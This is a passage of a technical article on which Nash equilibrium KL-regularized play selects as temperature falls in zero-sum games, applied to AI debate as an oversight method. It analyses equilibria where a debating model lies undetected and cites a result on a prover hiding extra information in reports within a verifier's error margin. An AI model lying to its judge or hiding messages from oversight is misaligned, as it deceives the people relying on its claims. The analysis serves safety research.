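# Which Nash equilibrium the vanishing-regularization limit selects in zero-sum games

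## What is a regularized equilibrium, and why is there a choice between Nash equilibria?

A two-player zero-sum game is a contest in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Examples are two-person poker and a debate in which a judge names a single winner. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Many zero-sum games have infinitely many Nash equilibria, and each player gets the same payoff in all of them, so the theory of optimal play gives no reason to expect one over another.

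Regularization gives a reason to distinguish between Nash equilibria. It penalizes each player for straying from some fixed starting strategy, which leaves the game with exactly one equilibrium. As the penalty shrinks to zero, that equilibrium approaches one particular Nash equilibrium of the original game. Which one it approaches also matters for AI, because developers often train language models with a penalty of this form, and AI debate, a proposal for keeping such models honest, trains them on a zero-sum game.

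### Values and optimal sets

Suppose the first player has m strategies and the second has n. A payoff matrix A records what happens: the entry A_ij is the amount the second player pays the first when they choose strategies i and j. Either player may randomize. A mixed strategy for the first player is a list of probabilities x = (x_1, …, x_m) that add up to 1, and the second player has a similar list y. The expected payoff is

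x'Ay = the sum over all i and j of x_i A_ij y_j,

which the first player tries to make large and the second tries to make small.

If the first player commits to a strategy x, that player is guaranteed at least the minimum over y of x'Ay. Choosing x to make this guarantee as large as possible gives max over x of min over y of x'Ay. Similarly, the second player can commit to a y that keeps the payoff at or below min over y of max over x of x'Ay. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two numbers are equal, and their common value is called the value of the game, v. A strategy that guarantees its player the value is optimal, and a player's optimal set consists of all that player's optimal strategies.

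The Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs (x, y) in which both strategies are optimal. If x guarantees at least v and y limits the payoff to at most v, then the payoff is v and neither player can improve on it by deviating. Conversely, in any Nash equilibrium, y is a best reply to x, so the payoff equals the amount x guarantees, which is at most v. Likewise, x is a best reply to y, so the payoff equals the maximum that y allows, which is at least v. The payoff is therefore v, and both strategies are optimal.

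It follows that equilibria are interchangeable. If (x1, y1) and (x2, y2) are both Nash equilibria, then so are (x1, y2) and (x2, y1), with the same payoff. *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) proves this for zero-sum games with any payoff function. Games outside the zero-sum class usually lack this property because their players may need to coordinate, while players in a zero-sum game have nothing to coordinate. For example, two oncoming drivers are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

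Each optimal set is also a convex polytope (a point, a segment, a polygon or a higher-dimensional version of these), because a strategy x is optimal when it satisfies n linear inequalities, one requiring it to earn at least v against each of the opponent's n pure strategies. Any mixture of two optimal strategies is therefore optimal too. *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023) points out that a game has either one Nash equilibrium or infinitely many.

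All Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, but *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) stresses that they can use different actions and can fare differently against an opponent who makes mistakes. They are sure to do equally well only against an opponent who replies perfectly.

### The penalty and its temperature

Now give each player a reference policy: a fixed probability distribution over that player's strategies, x0 for the first player and y0 for the second. The penalty depends on how far a player's strategy lies from the reference, and the usual measure of that is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

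KL(x||r) = the sum over i of x_i log(x_i / r_i).

The divergence is zero when x equals r and positive otherwise. For a player with two strategies and a reference that gives each of them probability 1/2, playing them with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 gives a divergence of about 0.13, and always playing the first gives log 2, about 0.69. If the reference gives a strategy probability zero, using that strategy at all makes the divergence infinite, so the reference removes it from the game. From here on, every reference gives every strategy positive probability.

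The entropy of a strategy x, H(x) = −(the sum over i of x_i log x_i), measures how evenly x spreads its probability. When the reference r is uniform over m strategies, KL(x||r) = log m − H(x), so penalizing divergence from r is the same as rewarding entropy.

With both penalties added, the first player chooses x to maximize, and the second chooses y to minimize,

x'Ay − τ KL(x||x0) + τ KL(y||y0).

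The second penalty has a plus sign because the second player tries to minimize the total. The weight τ is called the temperature. *Incentivize without Bonus* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies this objective with a separate reference for each player. The regularized equilibrium is the equilibrium of the penalized game. When the references are uniform, it is also called the quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 to describe players who observe their payoffs with random noise.

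To find the equilibrium, hold y fixed. The first player's pure strategies then have known payoffs (Ay)_i. At the best x, the derivative of the objective with respect to each x_i must equal a common constant λ, the multiplier for the constraint that probabilities add up to 1:

(Ay)_i − τ log(x_i / x0_i) − τ = λ.

Solving for x_i gives the first equation below. The same steps for the second player, with the sign of the payoff reversed, give the second:

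x_i = x0_i exp((Ay)_i / τ) / Z

y_j = y0_j exp(−(A'x)_j / τ) / W

Here (A'x)_j is the payoff when the second player uses pure strategy j against x, and Z and W are the constants that make each player's probabilities sum to 1. Each equation is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them. Each player's strategy depends on the other's, so a regularized equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning a pair (x, y) that satisfies both equations at once.

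Dividing one strategy's equation by another's shows that, at temperature τ, a payoff advantage of d multiplies a strategy's odds, relative to the reference odds, by exp(d/τ). An advantage of 1 multiplies them by about 2.7 at temperature 1 and by about 22,000 at temperature 0.1. Two strategies with equal payoffs keep their reference odds at every temperature. Only the ratio of payoff to temperature enters the equations, so careful players with low stakes can't be distinguished by behavior alone from careless players with high stakes, as Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) observe in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*.

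### Why the penalized game has only one equilibrium

Without the penalty, the payoff is linear in x, so several strategies can tie for best, and any mixture of them is then an equally good reply. The KL term is strictly convex, so with it every opposing strategy has a single best reply. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) shows that a player who uses x instead of the softmax reply b loses exactly τ KL(x||b), which is positive unless x = b.

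The penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. At least one exists, by a version of the minimax theorem for functions that are concave in x and convex in y. Suppose there were two, (x1, y1) and (x2, y2). The penalized game is still zero-sum, so its equilibria are interchangeable and (x2, y1) is also an equilibrium. Then x1 and x2 are both best replies to y1. But y1 has only one best reply, so x1 = x2, and the same argument gives y1 = y2. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) proves uniqueness whenever both temperatures are above zero and both references have full support, even if the temperatures differ.

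This unique equilibrium is usually not a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Researchers measure the gap by exploitability, the total that the two players could gain by best responding to each other's current strategy. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (2026), which trains game-playing agents with a penalty toward a fixed uniform policy, states that exploitability therefore stays above some positive floor at a fixed positive temperature, however long training runs.

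When the reference strategies are uniform, a player's divergence from the reference is at most the logarithm of that player's number of strategies. If the players have m and n strategies, then at the regularized equilibrium the first can gain at most τ log m in the original game by switching, and the second at most τ log n, because a larger gain would outweigh the penalty for switching. Both bounds go to zero as the temperature τ does, so any limit of the regularized equilibria is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. If that game has only one Nash equilibrium, the regularized equilibria converge to it.

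### AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game of argument. Two models answer a question and take turns making statements, a human judge decides who won, and training rewards each model for winning. The aim is to supervise models on questions too hard for the judge to answer alone. The proposal rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his coauthors hoped that, if this is true, both models would tell the truth in all Nash equilibria of the game. A single equilibrium with some lying in it would be a counterexample.

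Later versions often give the two sides different roles. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a generator solved mathematics problems, a critic argued that the solutions were wrong, and a weaker model with frozen weights judged. If six of eight sampled judge votes favored the generator, the generator received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. These rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, but subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing its equilibria. One model played both generator and critic, and it had gone through supervised fine-tuning before the debates began.

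Such a starting model is the natural reference policy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained debaters with a variant of Direct Preference Optimization, which is derived from a reward objective with a KL penalty toward the starting model. Zhang and colleagues likewise model language-model alignment as a KL-penalized zero-sum game whose payoff is the rate at which people prefer one response to another.

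### The challenge game

Even a very small debate can have both honest and partly dishonest equilibria. In the challenge game, a proposer either tells the truth or lies. A critic, who cannot see which, either accepts the claim or challenges it. A challenge always reveals the truth. The proposer's payoffs are below, and the critic's are their negatives.

| | Critic accepts | Critic challenges |
|---|---|---|
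| Proposer is honest | 0 | +1 |
| Proposer lies | 0 | −3 |

The critic loses 1 for an unfounded challenge and gains 3 for a justified one. The proposer gets the same payoff for an accepted claim whether or not it is true, because a judge who sees no objection cannot reward a true claim more than a false one that looks equally good.

Let p be the probability that the proposer lies and q the probability that the critic challenges. The proposer's expected payoff is

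q × ((1 − p) × 1 + p × (−3)) = q(1 − 4p).

The proposer can guarantee itself at most 0, and any lying rate p from 0 to 1/4 does so. If p is below 1/4, the bracket is positive, so the critic does best never to challenge and the proposer gets 0. If p is exactly 1/4, the payoff is 0 whatever the critic does. If p is above 1/4, the critic does best to challenge every time, and the proposer loses 4p − 1.

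If the critic challenges with probability q, the proposer's best reply is complete honesty, which gives the proposer a payoff of q. The critic can therefore hold the proposer to 0 only by never challenging. This is the critic's only optimal strategy, and the value of the game is 0. The proposer's optimal strategies are all the lying rates from 0 to 1/4, and each forms a Nash equilibrium with a critic who never challenges.

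Honesty is never worse for the proposer than lying, and it is better whenever the critic challenges. If the critic challenges by accident one time in a hundred, an honest proposer gets an average payoff of 0.01, while one who lies a quarter of the time gets 0. But the critic never challenges at a Nash equilibrium, so honesty and lying give the same payoff there. The equilibria are still very different for someone relying on the proposer's claims, because one has no false claims, while in another a quarter of the claims are false and the critic accepts them all.

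When the penalties are added, the critic sometimes challenges. With uniform reference policies for both players and a temperature of 1, the softmax equations reduce to p/(1 − p) = exp(−4q) and q/(1 − q) = exp(−(1 − 4p)). In their solution, the proposer lies about 16% of the time and the critic challenges about 41% of the time. Exploitability is about 0.41, so this solution is far from any Nash equilibrium. As the temperature falls toward zero, the critic's challenge rate must also fall to zero, because never challenging is its only optimal strategy. Nothing so far determines which lying rate between 0 and 1/4 the proposer approaches. The critic's increasingly rare challenges push the proposer toward honesty, while the penalty pulls it toward the reference policy, and both effects fade together as the temperature falls.

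## Do debates have more than one optimal strategy?

The reference policy can affect the outcome of the challenge game only because the proposer has a range of optimal lying rates. If a debate had a single equilibrium, there would be nothing to select, and an old theorem suggests that nearly all games have only one.

### Why a typical game has only one equilibrium

Shapley, Karlin and Bohnenblust (1949), in *Solutions of Discrete, Two-Person Games*, proved that the payoff matrices with a unique equilibrium are open and dense among all matrices of a given size. "Dense" means that any matrix can be turned into one with a unique equilibrium by an arbitrarily small change to its payoffs. "Open" means that a game with a unique equilibrium still has one after any small enough change to its payoffs.

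Their proof of density shows that if a player has two optimal strategies, then at least one of a finite list of determinants, each computed from part of the payoff matrix, is zero. In the challenge game, that determinant is the difference between the proposer's payoffs for an accepted true claim and an accepted lie, which are both 0. If the proposer earned 0.01 less for an accepted lie, complete honesty would be the only optimal strategy.

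If payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, such a determinant is zero with probability zero, so the game almost surely has a unique equilibrium. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) cites this as well known. However, uniqueness is stable only if it holds for both players. *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?* (2009) shows that one player's optimal strategy can be unique in one game but not in every game close to it.

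### Where exact ties come from

The theorem applies to payoffs that can vary independently, but the rules of a debate make many payoffs equal, because a judge who names a winner or declares a draw can give only three different payoffs.

Coarse verdicts don't always produce several equilibria, though. If two debaters choose from the same list of arguments, and the judge always names a winner when their choices differ, the game has a unique equilibrium. Fisher and Ryan proved this in 1992, as *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016) recounts. A second equilibrium would require certain determinants to be zero, but in this game they are odd numbers. The result depends on both debaters having the same list. In a debate between a proposer and a critic, the proposer's arguments never compete with each other, so two of them can both beat every criticism, and any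 mixture of the two is then optimal.

If the judge's verdict is partly random, the relevant payoff is the probability of winning, which can take any value from 0 to 1. Two arguments would then tie exactly only by coincidence or because of something in the rules.

A debate can have more than one optimal strategy if its rules allow a margin of error. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyzes a protocol in which a prover goes through a computation step by step and reports the probability that the next bit is 1. A cross-examiner can dispute any report. The verifier then estimates the probability by sampling, and rules against the prover only if the report is off by at least 1/(4d). Here d is at least 150 and grows with the sensitivity of the computation, so the margin is at most about 0.0017. The prover can shift its reports within this margin without hurting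 its chance of winning, and can use the shifts to pass on information unrelated to the debate. Holland and colleagues show that the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though the verdict stays correct.

Debates with several turns also have ties in branches that play never reaches. Suppose the proposer can rebut a challenge. A complete strategy specifies the rebuttal even if no challenge comes, and against a critic who never challenges, every rebuttal gives the same payoff. *A Characterization of Nash Equilibrium in Behavioral Strategies through Local Sequential Rationality* (2025) notes that Nash equilibrium does not restrict behavior at points that play reaches with probability zero. Changing the payoffs at the ends of the debate does not break these ties, because strategies that differ only in an unreached branch lead to the same end.

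According to *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025), all the equilibria in one connected family produce the same outcome unless a special coincidence links the payoffs at different ends of the game. A zero-sum game has only one such family, because each player's set of optimal strategies is convex. Unreached branches by themselves therefore let equilibria differ only in what the debaters would have said on those branches. Equilibria can differ in the lies that debaters actually tell only if different ends of the debate have tied payoffs.

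The challenge game has a tie of this kind, since an accepted truth and an accepted lie are different outcomes with the same payoff, 0. A real judge might break the tie by preferring the style of one text, but that text need not be the true one.

### Three kinds of debate

Small changes to the challenge game show how the payoff for an accepted lie determines what kind of equilibria a debate has.

**Every equilibrium is honest.** Suppose the judge catches some lies without help, so the proposer loses 1 on average when a lie is accepted. The proposer can also choose between a short and a long honest argument.

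| | Critic accepts | Critic challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, short argument | 0 | +1 |
| Honest, long argument | 0 | +1 |
| Lie | −1 | −3 |

Lying now lowers the proposer's payoff whatever the critic does, so no optimal strategy includes it. The game still has infinitely many equilibria, because the proposer can mix the short and long arguments in any proportion. Regularization selects one of these mixtures, but the choice affects only the length of the argument. Irving and his coauthors hoped that debate would be like this.

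**The only equilibrium includes lies.** Suppose instead that false claims can be more impressive than true ones, so an accepted lie earns the proposer 1.

| | Critic accepts | Critic challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | +1 |
| Lie | +1 | −3 |

If the proposer never lied, the critic would never challenge, and lying would then pay off. If the proposer always lied, the critic would always challenge, and honesty would pay off. In equilibrium, the proposer lies a fifth of the time and the critic challenges a fifth of the time, so the critic accepts a lie in 16% of debates. Lying is part of optimal play here, like bluffing in poker. Because the equilibrium is unique, no choice of reference policy can remove lying from the limit.

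In the original challenge game, an accepted lie has the same payoff as an accepted truth. The equilibria of this game range from honest to partly deceptive.

| | Critic accepts | Critic challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | +1 |
| Lie | 0 | −3 |

Here the choice of equilibrium determines how often the proposer lies, from never to a quarter of the time.

The three games are closely related. Let c be the payoff for an accepted lie. When c is positive, the critic is indifferent between accepting and challenging if pc = 1 − 4p, which gives a lying rate of

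p = 1/(4 + c).

As the reward for lying falls, the critic challenges less often, so the proposer lies more. At c = 0.01, the proposer lies 24.9% of the time and the critic challenges 0.25% of the time. But at c = −0.01, the proposer never lies.

This considerably weakens the objection from uniqueness. Nearly every game close to the challenge game has a unique equilibrium, but it lies near one end of the original range. A tiny bias in the judge determines whether the proposer is completely honest or lies about as much as the original game allowed. A bias that small also has little influence on regularized play until the temperature is very low.

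### What debate theorists ask for

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a protocol as successful if every equilibrium of its game leads the answering debater to answer almost all questions correctly. The challenge game has an honest equilibrium, but it fails this test because some of its other equilibria contain many lies.

In their own protocol, a prover, Alice, answers a question and breaks the answer into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, assigns a probability to each one. Alice picks one to debate further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues this way until a human judges the last claim. Alice earns rewards for correctly identifying the direction of Bob's errors, plus a small opening reward if her answer agrees with Bob's initial estimate.

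Their result is about Stackelberg equilibria, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses a best reply. Alice leads. The result uses an error parameter ε, a stability parameter ρ and the number of levels d in the breakdown, and it has four assumptions:

- Alice has some available strategy that answers the main question and every subquestion correctly.
- The argument is stable. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ.
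- Bob can use somewhat more computation than Alice, including repeated queries to Alice's own strategy.
- Play is close to equilibrium, so that each player's strategy is within α of the best available, where α is less than ε/ρ^(d+1).

If the first two assumptions each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every such equilibrium.

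The proof compares two payoffs. An honest Alice can secure at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob. If Alice answers a share γ of questions wrongly, Bob can hold her payoff to at most (1 − γ + ε)/ρ^(d+1). She therefore does worse than an honest Alice if γ exceeds 3ε, and the slack in the approximate equilibrium raises this threshold by less than 2ε. In the challenge game, by contrast, a proposer who lies a quarter of the time does as well as an honest one.

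The conditions can be strict. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. Then ρ is 4. With three levels and ε = 0.01, the guarantee that fewer than 5% of answers are wrong requires α to be below about 0.00004. When *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarized an earlier version, the researcher Beth Barnes objected that that version's stability condition excluded arguments in which errors accumulate, such as proofs that need every step to be right. The 2026 paper corrects the definition of stability, but such proofs are still hard to handle because a proof with 20 necessary steps at each level has ρ = 20, which lowers the limit on α to about 0.00000006.

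A guarantee for every Stackelberg equilibrium is close to a guarantee for every optimal strategy, because in a zero-sum game, a leader who can commit to a randomized strategy does best by choosing one from the leader's optimal set. The match isn't exact because the theorem treats Alice's strategies as fixed functions of the question and the debate so far.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Alice defends a claim by breaking it into subclaims, and Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim to debate further. If the claim is true, an honest Alice can win against any Bob. If it is false, an honest Bob can win with overwhelming probability against any Alice. The paper describes honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. Its guarantee holds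 for each question rather than on average.

Dominance would not be enough if it meant only that honesty is never worse than lying, because this is already true of the proposer in the challenge game. A stronger result follows from the fact that every equilibrium of a zero-sum game has the same payoff. If an honest debater can force the right verdict, every equilibrium produces the right verdict with overwhelming probability. But equilibrium does not restrict the losing debater's arguments, because a debater who is going to lose anyway has no reason to prefer a true argument to a false one.

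*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves a similar result for a game that isn't zero-sum. A translator rewrites a model's solution so that a weaker verifier can check it. The verifier leads, and the Stackelberg equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator keeps the original answer and the verifier can reliably check the translator's proofs. Many verifiers meet this condition, because a verifier may reject correct proofs that neither the translator nor its adversary ever writes.

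### The choice that remains within an error bound

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent trained through debate is safe. It describes a debate game as honest if, at equilibrium, no dishonest answer would earn a debater more reward. This description permits ties between honest and dishonest answers, so the challenge game satisfies it. A lie never earns more than the truth in that game, yet a quarter of the proposer's claims can be false.

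The second key claim in their safety argument is that, in any approximate global equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. The challenge game satisfies this only if ε′ is at least 1/4, so a developer can't establish the error bound just by showing that lying earns no more than honesty.

More than one equilibrium can satisfy even a good error bound. Suppose a justified challenge in the challenge game earns the critic 19 instead of 3. At lying rate p, the proposer's payoff when challenged is 1 − 20p, so every lying rate from 0 to 5% is optimal. All the equilibria satisfy a 5% error bound, but over 10,000 questions, one gives no false answers and another gives about 500, all of which the critic accepts.

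Even when honesty is the only exact equilibrium, the proposer can sometimes lie in an approximate equilibrium. If an accepted lie lowers the proposer's payoff by 1, lying 5% of the time lowers its expected payoff by only 0.05. Every lying rate from 0 to 5% is then part of an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.05. Real training stops at approximate equilibria, so we can't infer exactly how honest the trained system will be from a proof that honesty is uniquely optimal.

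How much this matters depends on where the errors fall. A system with an average error bound of 5% could be wrong about every question on a sensitive topic if that topic made up 5% of all questions. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that each error does as much harm as it can, and argue that the agent's working environment can tolerate that many errors. If they are right about the environment, any equilibrium within the bound is acceptable. They treat all approximate global equilibria alike, but worry that training might not reach one, mainly because a model might avoid trying strategies that training would reward.

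### Can a scoring rule make honesty the only equilibrium?

The guarantees for debate assume that human judgment is reliable on the simplest questions. Abram Demski and Rohin Shah, two AI alignment researchers, discussed what happens when a judge can be fooled at every step. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski proposed scoring each argument as it is made. A debater whose reply convinces the judge that the previous argument fails gains 1 point and the other debater loses 2, while a debater who concedes gets 0.

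The extra penalty, which Demski meant to encourage debaters to concede, makes the game no longer zero-sum. If the penalty for a defeated argument were only 1 point, a debater could gain a point with a false reply and break even if it was refuted, or keep the point if the debate ended first. With a penalty of 2, a debater whose lie is refuted loses a point overall. Demski assumed that every dishonest argument has a refutation, and concluded that honesty is an equilibrium. But Demski recognized that the game might have other equilibria, because a false refutation might convince the judge too.

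Shah pointed out that the larger penalty could also protect lies. If the first debater lies, the second debater earns 1 point for an honest refutation, but loses 2 if the first debater then answers it with another convincing lie. If that happens with probability r, refuting the lie earns 1 − 2r points on average, so the second debater should concede whenever r is above 1/2.

Shah then argued more generally that if every argument, honest or dishonest, has a reply that would convince the judge, the players can't tell from the game which arguments are honest. In that case, every honest strategy has an equivalent that is sometimes dishonest, and no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski agreed and added a note to the post conceding that the post gave little reason to prefer scoring that isn't zero-sum.

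They disagreed about what to assume instead. Shah thought debate needs some honest arguments that have no convincing reply. If debates are long enough to reach such arguments, the honest debater can always finish with one, and honesty is the only equilibrium. If most but not all disputes end this way, honesty is usually advantageous, but a debater can sometimes replace it with a dishonest strategy of equal value. This gives the same kind of range of optimal strategies as in the challenge game.

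Demski preferred the weaker assumption that convincing lies may always exist but are harder to find than honest refutations. Under this assumption, honesty needn't be the only equilibrium, but training might still reach an honest one because it finds the honest replies first. The case for debate would then depend on which equilibrium training selects.

Shah's argument is consistent with the theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues because their protocol ends with a human judgment that they assume is correct. This gives the players a reason to treat true and false claims differently. In the challenge game, a challenge also reveals the truth, but the critic never makes one at equilibrium.

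## Which equilibrium does the limit select, and why?

As the temperature falls to zero, each player's strategy approaches the optimal strategy with the smallest KL divergence from that player's reference policy. In the challenge game with uniform references, the proposer lies half the time under the reference policy, while the optimal lying rates run from 0 to 1/4. The proposer's lying rate therefore approaches 1/4, the optimal rate closest to the reference.

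Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, called the closest member of a convex set the I-projection of the reference. Another name for it is the KL projection. Csiszar treated KL divergence as a kind of squared distance and proved an analogue of Pythagoras' theorem. If q is the projection of a reference r onto a convex set, then every p in the set satisfies

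KL(p||r) ≥ KL(p||q) + KL(q||r).

KL divergence is only partly like a distance, because KL(p||r) and KL(r||p) usually differ. In both the regularized game's penalty and the projection, the player's strategy comes first and the reference second.

### The theorem

Let A be a payoff matrix with value v, and let X* and Y* be the two players' optimal sets. Suppose the references x0 and y0 give every strategy positive probability. For each temperature τ above zero, let (x_τ, y_τ) be the regularized equilibrium. Then, as τ goes to zero,

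x_τ approaches the KL projection of x0 onto X*, and

y_τ approaches the KL projection of y0 onto Y*.

Each optimal set has exactly one projection. The set is closed and bounded and the divergence is continuous, so some member attains the minimum. If two members attained it, the strategy halfway between them would also be optimal, and by strict convexity its divergence would be below the minimum, which is impossible.

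The theorem implies that the second player's reference has no effect on the first player's limit. In the challenge game, a critic whose reference challenges half the time and one whose reference challenges once in a million debates lead to the same lying rate in the limit, although the rates can be very different at any particular temperature above zero.

### The proof

Write F(x, y) for the penalized payoff at temperature τ:

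F(x, y) = x'Ay − τ KL(x||x0) + τ KL(y||y0).

At the regularized equilibrium, the first player can't raise F by changing x_τ, and the second player can't lower it by changing y_τ. So for all strategies x and y,

F(x, y_τ) ≤ F(x_τ, y_τ) ≤ F(x_τ, y).

Now take any Nash equilibrium (x*, y*) of the original game. Put x = x* on the left and y = y* on the right, and leave out the middle term. This gives F(x*, y_τ) ≤ F(x_τ, y*), or in full,

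x*'Ay_τ − τ KL(x*||x0) + τ KL(y_τ||y0) ≤ x_τ'Ay* − τ KL(x_τ||x0) + τ KL(y*||y0).

The optimal strategy x* earns at least v against every opposing strategy, including y_τ. Likewise, y* concedes at most v to every opposing strategy, including x_τ. Therefore

x*'Ay_τ ≥ v ≥ x_τ'Ay*.

The payoff on the left of the long inequality is at least as large as the payoff on the right, so the inequality still holds without them. Dividing by τ and rearranging gives

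KL(x_τ||x0) + KL(y_τ||y0) ≤ KL(x*||x0) + KL(y*||y0).

This bound holds at every temperature and for every Nash equilibrium, but it applies only to the total divergence, not to each player's. In the challenge game at temperature 1, with uniform references, the proposer's divergence is about 0.25 and the critic's is about 0.02. At the Nash equilibrium where the proposer lies a quarter of the time, they are about 0.13 and 0.69. The proposer is further from its reference at temperature 1 than at this equilibrium, but the total is still lower at temperature 1.

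To finish the proof, let τ go to zero. The strategies stay in a bounded set, so along some sequence of falling temperatures they converge to a pair (x̄, ȳ). The penalties vanish from the equilibrium conditions in the limit, so this pair is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The references have full support, which makes the divergences continuous, so the bound carries over:

KL(x̄||x0) + KL(ȳ||y0) ≤ KL(x*||x0) + KL(y*||y0) for every Nash equilibrium (x*, y*).

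Equilibria of a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so any x* in X* forms a Nash equilibrium with ȳ. Choosing y* = ȳ cancels the second player's terms and leaves KL(x̄||x0) ≤ KL(x*||x0) for every x* in X*. Hence x̄ is the KL projection of x0 onto X*. By the same argument, ȳ is the KL projection of y0 onto Y*. Since every convergent sequence has this same limit, the regularized equilibria converge to it.

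The proof uses the zero-sum structure twice, once to put v between the two payoffs and once to separate the players. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) similarly compares two regularized equilibria at the same temperature to prove that the regularized equilibrium is unique.

### Tied strategies keep their reference odds

The projection is simplest when a player's optimal strategies are exactly the mixtures of some set of tied actions. Suppose the proposer can tell two kinds of lie, and a challenge exposes only one kind. The judge catches some lies of that kind even without a challenge.

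| | Critic accepts | Critic challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | +1 |
| Lie that survives a challenge | 0 | +1 |
| Lie that a challenge refutes | −1 | −3 |

The value is 0, and the proposer can guarantee it with any mixture of honesty and the surviving lie. Any use of the refutable lie lowers the guarantee. If the reference puts 90% on honesty, 8% on the surviving lie and 2% on the refutable lie, the limit removes the refutable lie and rescales the other two probabilities to sum to 1. The proposer is then honest with probability 0.90/0.98, about 91.8%, and tells the surviving lie with probability 0.08/0.98, about 8.2%.

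This is the reference conditioned on the tied actions: the probabilities it would assign if we learned that the proposer had chosen one of them. To see why it is the projection, let S be the set of tied actions, x0(S) their total reference probability, and r the conditioned reference. For any strategy x that uses only actions in S,

KL(x||x0) = KL(x||r) − log x0(S).

The last term doesn't depend on x, so the divergence is smallest when x = r. Regularization therefore removes the losing lie but leaves the odds between honesty and the tied lie at 90 to 8, the same as in the reference.

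### Other constraints change the odds

Optimal strategies often have to mix actions in particular proportions, and then conditioning can give a strategy that isn't optimal. One of Leal's test games has optimal strategies of the form (p, 2p, 1 − 3p), where p ranges from 0 to 1/3. The following payoffs produce this set.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | +2 | −2 |
| Middle | −1 | +1 |
| Safe | 0 | 0 |

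The first player must choose Middle exactly twice as often as Top, because otherwise the second player can profit by always choosing Left or always choosing Right. Any remaining probability goes to Safe. Each of the three actions appears in some optimal strategy, so conditioning a uniform reference on these actions would leave it at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is not optimal because it gives Middle and Top equal probability.

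The projection minimizes the divergence subject to that rule. Setting the derivative of the divergence along the segment to zero gives (1 − 3p)³ = 4p³, so p is about 0.218 and the selected strategy is about (0.218, 0.436, 0.346). With a reference of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the same calculation gives about (0.292, 0.585, 0.123). Changing the reference changes the selected strategy, but the game fixes the ratio of Top to Middle at 1 to 2.

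In general, the projection multiplies each reference probability by an exponential factor:

x_i = x0_i exp(the sum over j of λ_j A_ij) / Z.

Z makes the probabilities add to 1. The formula applies to every action i that at least one optimal strategy uses, and all other actions get probability zero. Each multiplier λ_j is nonnegative, and can be positive only if the selected strategy earns exactly v against the opponent's strategy j. Csiszár proved that projections onto sets with linear equality constraints have this exponential form. The inequalities that define an optimal set add only the condition that the multipliers can't be negative.

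The exponential factors come from the softmax equations for the regularized equilibrium, which multiply the reference odds between two actions by exp(d/τ), where d is their payoff difference. In the limit, d and τ both go to zero, but d/τ can approach a finite number. With the uniform reference in the example above, the second player chooses Left less often than Right, by about 0.23τ. This difference disappears in the limit, but its effect on payoffs divided by τ does not, so the first player's odds still change.

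The same thing happens in the challenge game. With uniform references, the critic's challenge rate is about 0.27τ as the temperature τ approaches zero. When challenged, the proposer earns 4 more by being honest than by lying, so honesty's average advantage is about 1.1τ. Regularization multiplies the reference odds of honesty by exp(1.1τ/τ), or about 3, so the odds rise from 1 to 1 in the reference to 3 to 1 in the limit. The proposer therefore lies 1/4 of the time, which is at the edge of the optimal set.

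If the proposer's reference has a lying rate of only 10%, it is already optimal and is its own projection, so the limiting rate is also 10%. At that rate, a challenge lowers the critic's expected payoff by 0.6, so challenges become exponentially rare as the temperature τ falls. Their effect on the proposer vanishes even after division by τ, so the proposer's odds of lying stay at their reference value in the limit.

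The projection can be on the edge of the optimal set, as it is at a lying rate of 1/4, but it never gives zero probability to an action that some optimal strategy uses. Csiszar's results imply this for any reference with full support. If a strategy gives an action zero probability, moving a small probability ε onto that action lowers the divergence by roughly ε log(1/ε). The other changes in the divergence are only proportional to ε, so the total divergence falls when ε is small enough. In the challenge game, the limit therefore can't be complete honesty unless the proposer's reference never lies.

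### Uniform references and maximum entropy

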